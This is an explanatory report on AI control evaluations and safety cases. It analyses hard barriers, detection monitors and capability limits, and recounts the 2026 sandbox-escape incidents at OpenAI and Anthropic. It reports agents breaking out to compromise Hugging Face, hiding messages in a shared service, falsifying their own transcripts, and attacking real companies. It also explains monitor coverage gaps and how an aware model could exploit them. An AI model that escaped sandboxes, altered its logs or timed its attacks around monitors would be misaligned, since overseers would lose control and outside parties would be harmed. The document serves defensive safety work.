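# Barriers, detection and capability limits: what makes an AI deployment safe in a control evaluation

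## What does a control evaluation test, and what can make its result safe?

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI system would prevent serious harm if the system tried to cause it. These tests matter most for agents, which are AI models that run commands, edit files and operate other software with little human supervision. An agent can do damage through its own actions, and its developer may not know whether training has left it misaligned, meaning that it has goals nobody intended. Control evaluation results usually serve as evidence in a safety case.

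Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. They divide it into four parts. The objective is the level of safety the developer has to reach, for example a yearly probability below one in ten million of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The arguments explain why the system meets the objective, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds. Because of scope, an agent with an internet connection and the same agent without one need separate safety cases. The developer has the burden of proof, so a reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

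Safety cases come from older industries. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to show safety by following design rules, but accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on this approach, because the rules gave developers little reason to assess the safety of the whole system. Safety cases have since spread to AI, and Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, finds them in the safety policies of leading developers and in international research agendas. Buhl and colleagues report that a safety case can give false assurance, because a good one is hard to write and review, and that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners believe it does.

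### How the test runs, and why it assumes an attempt

Google DeepMind's research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), describes the control evaluation as an extension of red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. In ordinary red teaming for misuse, the attackers play a malicious user. In a control evaluation, they take over the model itself, prompting it or training it further to pursue a harmless stand-in for the harm, and then observe how far it gets. For example, the red team might alter a coding assistant to plant hidden weaknesses in its code, while an opposing blue team tries to catch them, perhaps with a weaker AI model that flags suspicious code.

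How informative a control evaluation's result is depends on the set-up. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, says evaluators have to specify the environment in which the model works, the control mechanisms around it, and the limits on the red team, such as whether it may try one attack after another. Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation* that evaluators also sometimes relax a safeguard on purpose to observe behaviour it would suppress. This is a sensible way to study a model, but the result then applies to a deployment with weaker safeguards than the real one.

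What sets the test apart from most other safety testing is that it leaves propensity out. Propensity is how likely a model is to attempt a harmful act in the first place. For one opportunity to do harm, the full risk is a product:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(harm given an attempt)

A control evaluation estimates only the last term. It treats the attempt as given.

Control evaluations assume that the model will try to subvert its safeguards, mainly because evidence about propensity is poor. A misaligned model has an incentive to behave well while its developer watches, and it might misbehave only on rare inputs that no test contains. The DeepMind plan concludes that reliable methods for measuring misalignment do not yet exist. According to AISI, researchers also disagree widely about whether capable models will try to subvert their safeguards, and assuming the attempt lets people on both sides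 use the same result. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), which proposes control evaluations for American defence and intelligence agencies, gives a further reason: control measures are meant for cases where tests for misalignment have failed to catch a misaligned model. If the argument for the safeguards relied on those same tests, it would fail in the cases it was supposed to cover.

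*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) asks the evaluator to suppose that some of the models and users pursue their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe. Supposing only that the model tries something would be too weak, because the failure of a half-hearted attack is little evidence that a determined one would fail.

All this makes the test conservative. A model that would never attempt harm in practice can still fail a control evaluation, and its developer may then add unnecessary safeguards.

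### Three grounds for a safe result

Suppose a software company runs a coding agent on its own servers to write and test changes to its code. In a control evaluation, the red team gives the agent the goal of copying a folder of confidential files to a machine outside the company. At the end of the test, no copy has left the company. This might have happened for three different reasons, and each could be grounds for calling the deployment safe.

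The result may be safe because no route out exists. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits the files, tools and networks it can reach, and the sandbox has no connection to the outside. This is a hard barrier, a restriction that stops an action whether or not anyone recognises the action as harmful. For example, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) prohibits external network connections on the network where a developer trains and runs its models. In a lecture on agent permissions, UT Austin says such limits "hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing", because the operating system enforces them.

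Barriers make an AI system less useful. Clymer and colleagues rate isolation as potentially very strong evidence of safety, but doubt it will suit highly capable systems because most intellectual work requires some contact with the world. Even a coding agent may need to download a software library.

Another possibility is that the route is open and the agent starts to copy the files, but a detection mechanism stops the transfer. A detection mechanism is a process that detects harmful activity and triggers a response. The definition includes the response because an alarm doesn't prevent harm unless someone acts on it. Clymer and colleagues distinguish runtime filtering, which blocks a bad action before it executes, from catch-and-contain, which lets actions execute and shuts the system down once a bad one is detected. The difference matters a lot for stolen files, because shutting down the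 agent does not bring back a copy that is already on an outside machine. If the agent were instead planting weaknesses in code that the company will not release for a month, a reviewer who found them after a week would still be in time to fix them.

The files may also stay where they are because the agent cannot work out how to move them, even though the route is open and nobody is watching. It may never find the right credentials, or it may lose track partway through a transfer that takes several steps. To show that this capability limitation is real, and not the product of a weak test, evaluators need well-chosen substitute tasks and a serious effort to bring out the model's full ability.

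An observer who sees only that the files did not leave cannot tell these cases apart, but different changes can make each one unsafe. An administrator who opens a connection for software downloads removes the barrier without changing the agent's ability. A new model version can end the capability limitation even if the network and monitoring stay the same. Detection can weaken without any technical change if alerts pile up and the staff stop reading them.

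### The arithmetic of an attempt

For harm to follow from an attempt, the model has to be able to do the task, get past the barrier, and escape being stopped in time. The chain rule of probability turns this into a product:

P(harm given an attempt) = P(the model is able) × P(it passes the barrier, given able) × P(it is not stopped in time, given both)

The formula is an identity, so it does not assume that the safeguards are independent. But it holds only if each factor is conditional on the ones before it, which is easy to get wrong.

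Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company in the example tests its monitor on 100 attempts to copy files, in a set-up with no barrier. Ninety attempts are clumsy and would never have produced a working transfer, and ten are competent. The monitor flags all ninety clumsy attempts and five of the competent ones, so its recall, the share of harmful actions that it flags, is 95 per cent. Almost all of that recall comes from catching attempts that would have failed anyway. The risk is 5 per cent, because five attempts in a hundred are both competent and missed. The miss rate in the formula should therefore be the rate on competent attempts, which is 50 per cent. Multiplying the 10 per cent of attempts that are competent by the monitor's overall miss rate of 5 per cent would wrongly give a risk of 0.5 per cent.

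The same care applies to barriers. The formula depends on whether a sandbox holds against a model that can do the rest of the job, and a test with a weak model doesn't show that.

"Able" here means able to do the task with nothing in the way. Finding a gap in a sandbox or copying files without setting off the monitor also takes ability, but that ability is counted in the barrier and detection factors. A safe result can therefore depend on a capability limitation even when it seems to be due to the monitor, as when the agent can copy the files but can't do so unnoticed. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) argues more generally that arguments from inability and arguments from control both depend on the system's capabilities staying below some threshold, and that both will probably fail for sufficiently advanced systems.

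The formula also covers a single attempt, and repetition affects its factors differently. The model's capability is largely fixed, even if the evaluator is uncertain about it, so a hundred more attempts do not make an incapable model capable. But a monitor misses some fraction of attempts, so repetition can increase the chance that at least one gets through. If the monitor misses half of all competent attempts, independently each time, and the company lets the agent continue after a catch, the chance that at least one of five gets through is about 97 per cent. With the same monitor, the chance is 50 per cent if the company shuts the agent down at the first catch.

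### Relatives of the threefold division

The division into barriers, detection and capability limitations is an analytical tool based partly on two older sets of categories. It is not set out in any standard and has no single founding text.

The closer relative is the scheme of Clymer and colleagues, who sort arguments for the safety of an AI system into four types. They illustrate them with a robber who has not stolen a diamond:

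- **Inability:** the robber is an infant. The AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed.
- **Control:** the robber is in jail. The system could not cause a catastrophe given the measures around it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the robber does not steal. The system could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** the head of a security firm vouches for the diamond. Credible AI advisors judge the system to be safe.

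They expect developers to move down this list as systems grow more powerful.

In a standard inability argument, a red team lists the strategies by which the system, or people using it, could cause the unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted them. The team then designs substitute tasks that the system could do if it were able to carry out those strategies, and the system fails them even after training aimed at them. The developer must also defend three further claims: that such training brings out hidden ability, that the system will stay incapable throughout the deployment, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the system and its users are. Clymer and colleagues consider the last claim difficult to defend, because no team will think of everything.

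A control argument applies this whole structure to the narrower question of whether the system and its users can evade the control measures, so it is in effect an inability argument about a confined system. It also requires that the measures already restrict the system and that the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are secure, since a thief could run a stolen copy without safeguards.

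The capability ground therefore corresponds to inability, and propensity to trustworthiness. Barriers and detection both fall under control, where Clymer and colleagues list isolation and monitoring as separate examples. They are worth separating because they need different evidence. An engineer can inspect a network for a way out, whereas a monitor's reliability depends on what it detects. The two classifications differ on at least one method, unlearning, which is the deliberate removal of dangerous knowledge from a model. Clymer and colleagues put it under control, but under the threefold division it is a capability limitation.

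Other authors divide the field differently. Buhl and colleagues distinguish systems that are not capable enough, systems with effective safeguards, and systems that will not use their capabilities for harm. The DeepMind plan lists inability, supervision, incentives and understanding. It uses "control" as another name for supervision, which it summarises as noticing harmful outputs and correcting them. By that summary, a missing network connection is not part of control, but Clymer and colleagues treat it as a textbook example. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) complain that without a standard taxonomy, organisations use the same words differently and nobody can compare their claims. They propose categories that overlap by design.

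Control evaluation is also related to computer security. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022), the Indian edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 27002, sorts controls by when they act: preventive controls before an incident, detective controls as it occurs, and corrective controls afterwards. The American standards agency NIST (2024) includes Protect, Detect and Respond among the six functions of its cybersecurity framework. A detection mechanism, as defined above, combines detection and response. Neither scheme counts an attacker's incompetence as a control, which is reasonable for human intruders because a company cannot examine everyone who might attack it. A developer can examine its own model, so the model's capability limits can be a separate ground for judging a deployment safe.

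### Borderline cases

Many real safeguards look like barriers but are not. The test in most cases is whether the safeguard would still stop the action if nothing recognised the action as harmful.

Some classifiers, small models that sort inputs into categories, can also block actions. *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes one in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Before each tool call runs, the classifier checks it for risks such as mass deletion of files or theft of sensitive data, and blocks any call it classifies as risky. Anthropic made this the standard setting on several of its plans in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). This setup combines detection with a block. Even if the block always holds, it applies only to actions the classifier recognises as risky, so the evidence that matters is how often the classifier misses risky actions. The ISO standard similarly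 labels data leakage prevention, an equivalent tool for human staff, both preventive and detective.

Human approval belongs in the same class. A prompt that asks an employee to confirm each command stops a harmful command only if the employee sees what is wrong with it. Anthropic concedes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention.

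In Claude Code, the surrounding software enforces permission rules whatever the model does, but not every rule is a hard barrier. A rule that takes a tool away entirely is a hard barrier against using that tool. A rule that rejects commands matching a certain pattern is a barrier only against that pattern. Anthropic warns in its documentation that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program it names, since the same program can run in other forms. For limits that do not depend on the wording of a command, the company points users to sandboxing. A safety case that relies on a barrier should therefore name exactly what the barrier stops. "Exfiltration prevention" is too vague, because it can cover both barriers and detection. Under that heading, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* reproduces a NIST text that includes both disconnecting external network interfaces, which is a barrier,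 and analysing unusual traffic, which is detection.

A rule written into a prompt is not a barrier. Anthropic says such instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the software allows. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* recounts how a coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted a production database and the backups stored beside it. The agent's instructions forbade destructive commands that nobody had asked for. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*, the agent had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only a test copy. The written rule failed even though the deletion was a mistake rather than an attack. A prompt rule can lower the chance of an attempt, but that doesn't count in a control evaluation, because the evaluation starts from a model that is already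 breaking the rule.

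## How is it shown that a hard barrier holds?

Hard barriers work even when nothing looks wrong, which is a large advantage over the other two grounds. In an exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code ordinary-looking instructions that included sending secret credentials to an outside address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repetitions. A classifier had nothing unusual to catch, because the request came from the legitimate user. Anthropic concludes that the only protection in such a case is to restrict which files the agent can read and where it can send data.

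That advantage matters only if the barrier is closed, and the evidence for this depends on the kind of barrier.

### The main kinds of barrier

Complete network isolation removes every connection through which a model could reach outside machines. Many deployments use a weaker form, a filter that blocks outgoing traffic except to a list of approved destinations, so it is a barrier only against destinations not on the list. Anthropic learned the difference from an outsider's report about Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. The filter followed its rule in allowing traffic to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs, but a user's files ended up in a stranger's account on those servers. Anthropic now thinks of each approved destination as permission to do everything the destination allows.

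Sandboxes differ in how much they share with the machine they run on. A container, a light and common kind of sandbox, usually shares that machine's kernel (the core of the operating system), while a virtual machine has its own. Where a restriction is enforced also matters. Of the six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's virtual machine, only the two that operate from outside it would still work if an agent took full control of the inside.

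Withholding a permission leaves a route in place but denies the model the authority to use it. An agent that can only read a database can't delete records from it, and a password that never enters the sandbox can't leak from it. This protects only against actions that require the missing permission. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a small group of customers in April 2026, had no permission to manage access controls inside the company. But Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that limited permissions alone ruled out none of the six routes to harm the company examined, which include planting weaknesses in code and poisoning the training data of later models.

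Two-person approval means that software refuses an action, such as copying a model's weights or changing a firewall, until two authorised people have agreed to it. It is partly a barrier, because an agent acting alone can't go ahead, and partly detection, because once the agent asks for approval, the safeguard depends on people noticing a harmful request, as with any other human approval. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were presumably harmless, so this is not an error rate, but a second approver may add little if both expect to say yes. The barrier is easier to check. A tester can try the action with one approval, with two approvals from the same person, and with approval from an account that the agent has created for itself.

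### What a data limit buys

A limit on outgoing data caps how fast, or how much, a system can send. Suppose that the software company from the earlier example also stores a model of 2 terabytes, roughly a trillion parameters at two bytes each, and that its network allows 10 megabits per second of outgoing traffic. The time needed to copy the model out is its size in bits divided by the rate:

t = (2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte) / (10⁷ bits per second) = 1.6 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 18.5 days

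Copying the model therefore remains possible. The limit gives the company 18.5 days to notice the transfer and stop it, so the limit is of little use if nobody is monitoring.

The figure also depends on what the thief takes and how the limit is applied. A thief who accepts a copy compressed to half the size needs just over nine days. If the limit applies to each machine separately, ten machines that each send a tenth of the file finish in less than two days. The limit barely protects small secrets. At the same rate, a thief can send out a gigabyte of confidential documents in about 13 minutes and a list of passwords almost at once.

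A cap on the total amount of data sent is closer to a true barrier. If the network blocks all outgoing data after the first 100 gigabytes, nobody can send 2 terabytes through it, however long they wait, unless an administrator resets the counter.

### The evidence, step by step

Engineers have four main ways to support a claim such as that no data can pass from the coding agent's sandbox to a machine outside the company, each more demanding than the last.

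**Configuration audit.** An auditor reads the firewall rules, sandbox settings and account permissions, and compares them with the intended design. This takes little enough effort to do often. Anthropic asks organisations that run cybersecurity tests on its unreleased models to verify the configuration before every evaluation (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). By default the environment should have no internet access and only one outside connection, to the model.

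An audit shows what the settings are meant to do, but not whether the running system uses them, whether the auditor knew about every route, or whether the software enforces them without bugs. It also goes out of date as soon as someone changes a rule. A restriction can also look correct in an audit but take effect a moment too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to trust the project it came from.

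**Automatic tests of stated rules** check the running system. If the rule is that the sandbox and the payroll server must not communicate, a program inside the sandbox tries to connect to the server, and the test passes if every attempt fails. The company can repeat the test after each change and before each session. Connections also fail when the server is switched off, so the test needs a control: a machine that has permission should be able to connect at the same moment.

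Such tests cover only the rules that somebody thought to write. Two machines that can't connect directly can still exchange messages if both can write to a third. This happened at OpenAI in May 2026, according to its technical report on the Hugging Face incident. Agents in separate training runs had no intended way to communicate, but they shared access to an internal service that supplied software packages. They began to leave notes for one another there, using credentials the company had given them and without exploiting any flaw. A test of direct connections between their sandboxes would not have detected this channel.

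In **penetration testing**, people or models attack the barrier and look for undocumented ways through it. Anthropic asks its partners to use the model they are about to evaluate. The model first examines the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The test takes place under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Partners should also continue testing for a long time, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, and each run is another chance to find a way out.

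If *n* independent attempts to escape all fail, then with 95 per cent confidence the chance of success per attempt is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 failures it could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, and a developer that did 140,000 runs at that rate would see about 420 escapes. Real attempts give less evidence than independent ones because the same model tends to try the same ideas. The bound also applies only to attackers of the tester's ability, and models are quickly getting better at escaping. In UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, leading models often broke out of badly configured containers but solved none of the hardest scenarios. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) reports that a model released within two months of publication saturated the public benchmark.

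In **formal verification**, engineers write a mathematical model of the system, state the property they want, and have a computer check that the property holds in every case the model allows. For a network, a tool can translate the routing and firewall rules into logic and prove that no packet can travel from the sandbox to the outside, whereas a test tries only some packets. A well-known software example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers proved that its code meets its specification.

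The proof holds only if the running system matches the configuration in the mathematical model and the hardware behaves as modeled. The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware works correctly. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that let programs read protected memory because common processors did not isolate it as software designers had assumed. Some proofs also do not cover entire channels, such as leaks through the timing of operations. Larger systems are also harder to prove correct, and many sandboxes depend on an ordinary Linux kernel, which is thousands of times larger than seL4.

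Engineers can also prove the wrong property. Suppose they prove that no packet can go directly from the sandbox to the internet, but the sandbox can connect to a package service that has its own internet connection. The proof is correct, but the AI may still be able to reach the internet through that service.

### Misconfiguration and undiscovered flaws

A barrier can fail because someone set it up wrongly, or because it contains a flaw that nobody has found yet. A misconfiguration opens the barrier to any model that can use an ordinary connection. An undiscovered flaw opens it only to a model that is able to find and exploit it. If *m* is the chance that the barrier is misconfigured, and *u* is the chance that a given model can find a way through a correctly configured one, then:

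P(the barrier is open to this model) = m + (1 − m) × u

Only *u* depends on the model. Suppose, for illustration, that *m* is 2 per cent and that *u* is 0.1 per cent for this year's model. The total is about 2.1 per cent, nearly all of it from misconfiguration, so the sensible response is to check the settings more often. If next year's model is much better at finding flaws and *u* rises to 10 per cent, the total becomes 11.8 per cent even though the barrier is unchanged. Checking the settings more often would then remove only a small part of the risk.

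The line between the two failures is not perfectly sharp. Some misconfigurations take skill to use, and a published flaw that nobody has patched lies in between, because the model needs to exploit it but doesn't need to discover it. An evaluator can still use the distinction to decide which evidence carries over to a new model. A recent check of the settings can carry over if nobody has changed them since, but a penetration test by a weaker model can't.

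### The incidents of July 2026

Both failures occurred at leading developers within a few months of each other, in tests of the models' hacking ability. The developers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, so they had to rely mostly on the isolation of the test environment.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Much of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The immediate cause was a previously unknown vulnerability in the package service, which the test environment could reach even though it was meant to be isolated from the internet. Agents exploited the vulnerability from 8 July to get online. Part of the barrier did hold. When one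 agent broke out of its own sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly, OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then got out through the package service.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They obtained production credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, 11 days after the agents had reached the internet, and informed Hugging Face the next day. In 11 days, a connection with the earlier example's limit of 10 megabits per second could carry about 1.2 terabytes, which is more than half of the 2-terabyte model.

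The July flaw was at least the third in the same service. Agents had used one to reach the internet by 26 May and another to gain administrator rights over the service in late June. OpenAI did not stop the tests despite earlier warnings. It took the service offline on 5 July, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents found another way out a day later. Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, harshly criticizes this repair in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, pointing out that OpenAI rebuilt the machine without patching an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks.

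Repairs of this kind are weak evidence that a barrier holds. When attackers find three separate flaws in one component in about six weeks, it is natural to expect a fourth.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic checked 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents, involving six runs and three models. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but in all three incidents a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environments with a live connection that neither knew about. Because of this misconfiguration, the models had no barrier to get past.

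Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one belonging to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. Anthropic notes that the models used only basic techniques against these companies, which fits the general point that a model does not need exceptional ability to exploit a connection left open by misconfiguration.

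The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three by the next day, so the open connection had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

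These are the companies' own accounts, although both have brought in outside investigators. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because the models had written in their reasoning that they believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks that this reasoning was biased and that the models behaved recklessly. The conclusion about the barrier is the same under either view, because Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

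The two cases call for different evidence. Trying to open an outside web page from inside the test environment would probably have exposed Anthropic's problem before the first run. At OpenAI, the same attempt would have been blocked, which would have reassured everyone despite the flaw. An audit could have shown that the isolation depended on a single shared service, but finding the flaw itself required an attacker about as capable as the models.

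### One compromise must not be enough

OpenAI responded by changing the design. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) sets out a rule for isolating higher-risk work, which is that compromising one workload or one supporting service must not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. The environment of early July did not meet this rule, because control of the package service was enough to gain such access.

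The rule is based on the assumption that some component will fail, and it concerns what an attacker gains when that happens, so OpenAI doesn't have to find every flaw. It is also easier to test than a claim that the package service is secure, because testers can give themselves full control of one component, check whether they can reach the internet from there, and then do the same for the next component. The rule can't exclude an attacker who defeats two components in a row, and it gives much less protection if both contain the same flaw.

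The work delayed training at OpenAI, which paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and a significant number of other workloads were waiting to move to the new environments. The company also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, cut back on standing privileges, and began investing in using its own models to attack the boundaries continuously.

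Anthropic similarly admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It searched recent internal evaluations that used its own sandbox tools and found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had exploited various misconfigurations, but none of these led to a compromise of outside systems.

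It is not yet clear whether OpenAI's rule works in practice. Green reports that in late September the company paused training of its latest internal model after an agent contacted a chatbot outside its environment. OpenAI had said in August that it had only started to implement the new requirements, so the agent's environment may still have had the old design. The agent may instead have found a channel that the new design overlooked, which would be stronger evidence against the rule.

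### Siren: what models do when the barrier is weak

If sandboxes will sometimes be faulty, it is useful to know what a model does when it finds a gap. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an evaluation that Anthropic now runs on new Claude models before deployment. The model gets a routine task in a sandbox that researchers have deliberately weakened, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases.

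*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a news report for the Chinese site DoNews, describes Siren in more detail. Siren has 26 weakened sandboxes, including containers and virtual machines, and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait may be a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. A task may mention urgency or encourage the model to search widely, but it never tells or permits the model to leave the sandbox. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the weak one so an escape does no damage. The models run without the safeguards of the released products.

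The researchers distinguish between trying to reach outside, using what is there, and using it without reasonable grounds to think that this is allowed. The last of these, which they count as misaligned, has become much rarer. According to 杨, the rate was 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5 and 12.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1, but between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. Those newest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios. Anthropic is not sure why misaligned use fell.

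O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that a system prompt reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by 68 to 96 per cent, depending on the model. The prompt, the simplest mitigation they tested, describes the sandbox, states its limits and tells the model to stop and report if it lacks a permission. With it, the rate for the newest models fell to about 2 per cent or less. The researchers also tested auto mode, a classifier that checks each action before it runs, and tools that let the model view and report weaknesses in the sandbox. With all three mitigations together, the misaligned rate fell to zero for five models and to 0.1 per cent for Mythos 5.

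None of these measures closes the gap in the sandbox. The system prompt is a written rule, so it only influences the model's choices, and auto mode is a detection mechanism. The reporting tools also influence the model's choices at first, by giving it a better option than exploiting a weakness. Of the three, only the reporting tools can lead to a stronger barrier, if an engineer reads the report and fixes the fault.

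A control evaluation assumes that the model makes the attempt, so the 96 per cent is irrelevant to it. A developer could cite the figure in a safety case as evidence about propensity, with the caution that the scenarios are artificial. According to 杨, Anthropic warns that the Siren rates are not the probability of an escape in real use, and that the mitigations do not replace configuring the sandbox correctly and patching it.

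## How is it shown that detection works in time?

Some routes have to stay open. A coding agent that downloads libraries and calls other services needs a connection all day, so its developer has to notice when the agent misuses it. In July OpenAI did notice, but only after its agents had taken data from Hugging Face. For detection to prevent harm, five things have to go right:

- Coverage: the monitor has to examine the activity at all.
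- Recall: it has to flag the harmful action among everything it examines.
- False alarms: these have to be few enough that reviewers still take a real alert seriously.
- Speed: the alert has to reach someone who can act before the damage is permanent.
- Response: that person or system has to stop the action or reverse its effects.

The chance that all five hold is a product, in which each factor is conditional on the ones before it:

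P(stopped in time) = P(examined) × P(flagged) × P(taken seriously) × P(soon enough) × P(response works)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software company from the earlier example achieves 90, 80, 90, 80 and 95 per cent. Although each figure is at least 80 per cent, the company stops only about 49 per cent of harmful attempts. Raising the monitor's recall to 100 per cent would increase this to only about 62 per cent. Recall is the easiest of the five to measure, because a tester can run harmful transcripts through the monitor and count the flags, but on its own it is a poor guide to how much harm the company prevents.

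### Harm that staff can undo, and harm they can't

How fast detection has to be depends on when the damage becomes permanent. The delay before a response is a sum:

delay = time until the monitor reads the record + time in the review queue + time to decide + time to stop the agent

In the earlier example, the company had until the next release to find a weakness planted in its code, but could not recall files that had already left. Other harms fall in between. If an agent poisons the training data of a later model, then until people rely on that model, the developer can discard the data and retrain at some cost. If a password leaks, the company can change it but can't take back what a thief has already read with it.

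In after-the-fact review, the agent acts first and a monitor reads the record later, so this method suits recoverable harm. It doesn't slow the agent down, and the reviewer can see how the whole session turned out. Anthropic relies on it heavily to monitor Claude Mythos Preview inside the company. Anthropic also considers that catching a misaligned action helps to reduce future risk, and that for some minor harms this benefit outweighs the damage.

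Undoing harm requires a reliable record of what the agent did, and an agent may be able to alter that record. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the investigation by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, of the July incident at OpenAI. METR found that the agents had researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts, because they believed a scorer would read them, and had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes it found were all small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones. A developer can reduce this problem with a barrier, by storing logs where the agent has no permission to write.

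If the harm is irreversible, the check has to come before the action runs. This is harder because the monitor must judge the action without seeing its consequences, and every false alarm interrupts someone's work. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would stop five times a day. Anthropic accepts that after-the-fact monitoring is unsuitable for unrecoverable actions and points instead to blocking measures, which for its most autonomous internal uses of AI are sandboxes or the auto-mode classifier. It had tested neither measure against the six routes to harm in its risk report, and thought that Mythos Preview could probably bypass at least one of the two. The evidence for detection is therefore much better for recoverable harm.

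### Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview

According to Anthropic's April 2026 risk report, the company used two monitors, both based on the older model Claude Opus 4.6, to read the traffic of most internal users. One monitor reads only what the monitored model writes, including its reasoning. It covers all such output from the most common agent software, and 5 per cent of other output that contains reasoning and signs of tool use.

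The other monitor also receives the prompt, which for an agent normally includes the earlier steps of the session. It samples 25 per cent of the exchanges in which common agent software takes an action, 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and 0.02 per cent of all traffic. It also checks everything that the output monitor flags. Because most sessions are long, sampling 25 per cent of these agent exchanges reaches a larger share of sessions. If the sampling is independent, the chance that the monitor checks at least one action in a session of ten is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 per cent.

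There are larger gaps in sandboxes, where the two monitors cover only a minority of the agent's work. They leave out reinforcement learning, which has its own monitoring, and most evaluations. Models at both companies reached the internet during evaluations. Anthropic also concedes that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the gaps, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. It treats the gaps as a fixed reduction in recall because it doesn't expect Mythos Preview to exploit them. That assumption matters because a monitor with 80 per cent coverage fails to examine a fifth of attacks if they fall at random, but a model that knows where the gap is can put every attack there.

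To measure recall, Anthropic ran the monitors on several kinds of harmful transcript. The output monitor flagged conversations from all three models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. It also flagged 96 per cent of stealthy attempts from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model pursues a harmful side task while doing ordinary work, and 72 per cent of artificial examples of harmful reasoning. The table shows the results for the monitor that also sees the prompt. Unlike the earlier version, the current version reasons in writing before it gives a verdict.

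| Test set | Earlier version flagged | Current version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-effort attacks by a human tester, counted by strategy | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
| Best attack strategy by a human tester | about 0% | about 0% |
| Attacks generated by models | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Transcripts from an internal red-team exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Real internal cases of recklessness or security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
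| Artificial transcripts of dangerous behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| SHADE-Arena attempts, model reasoning in writing | 94% | 97% |
| SHADE-Arena attempts, no written reasoning | 89% | 94% |
| Minimal-LinuxBench, successful harmful attempts only | 70% | 93% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

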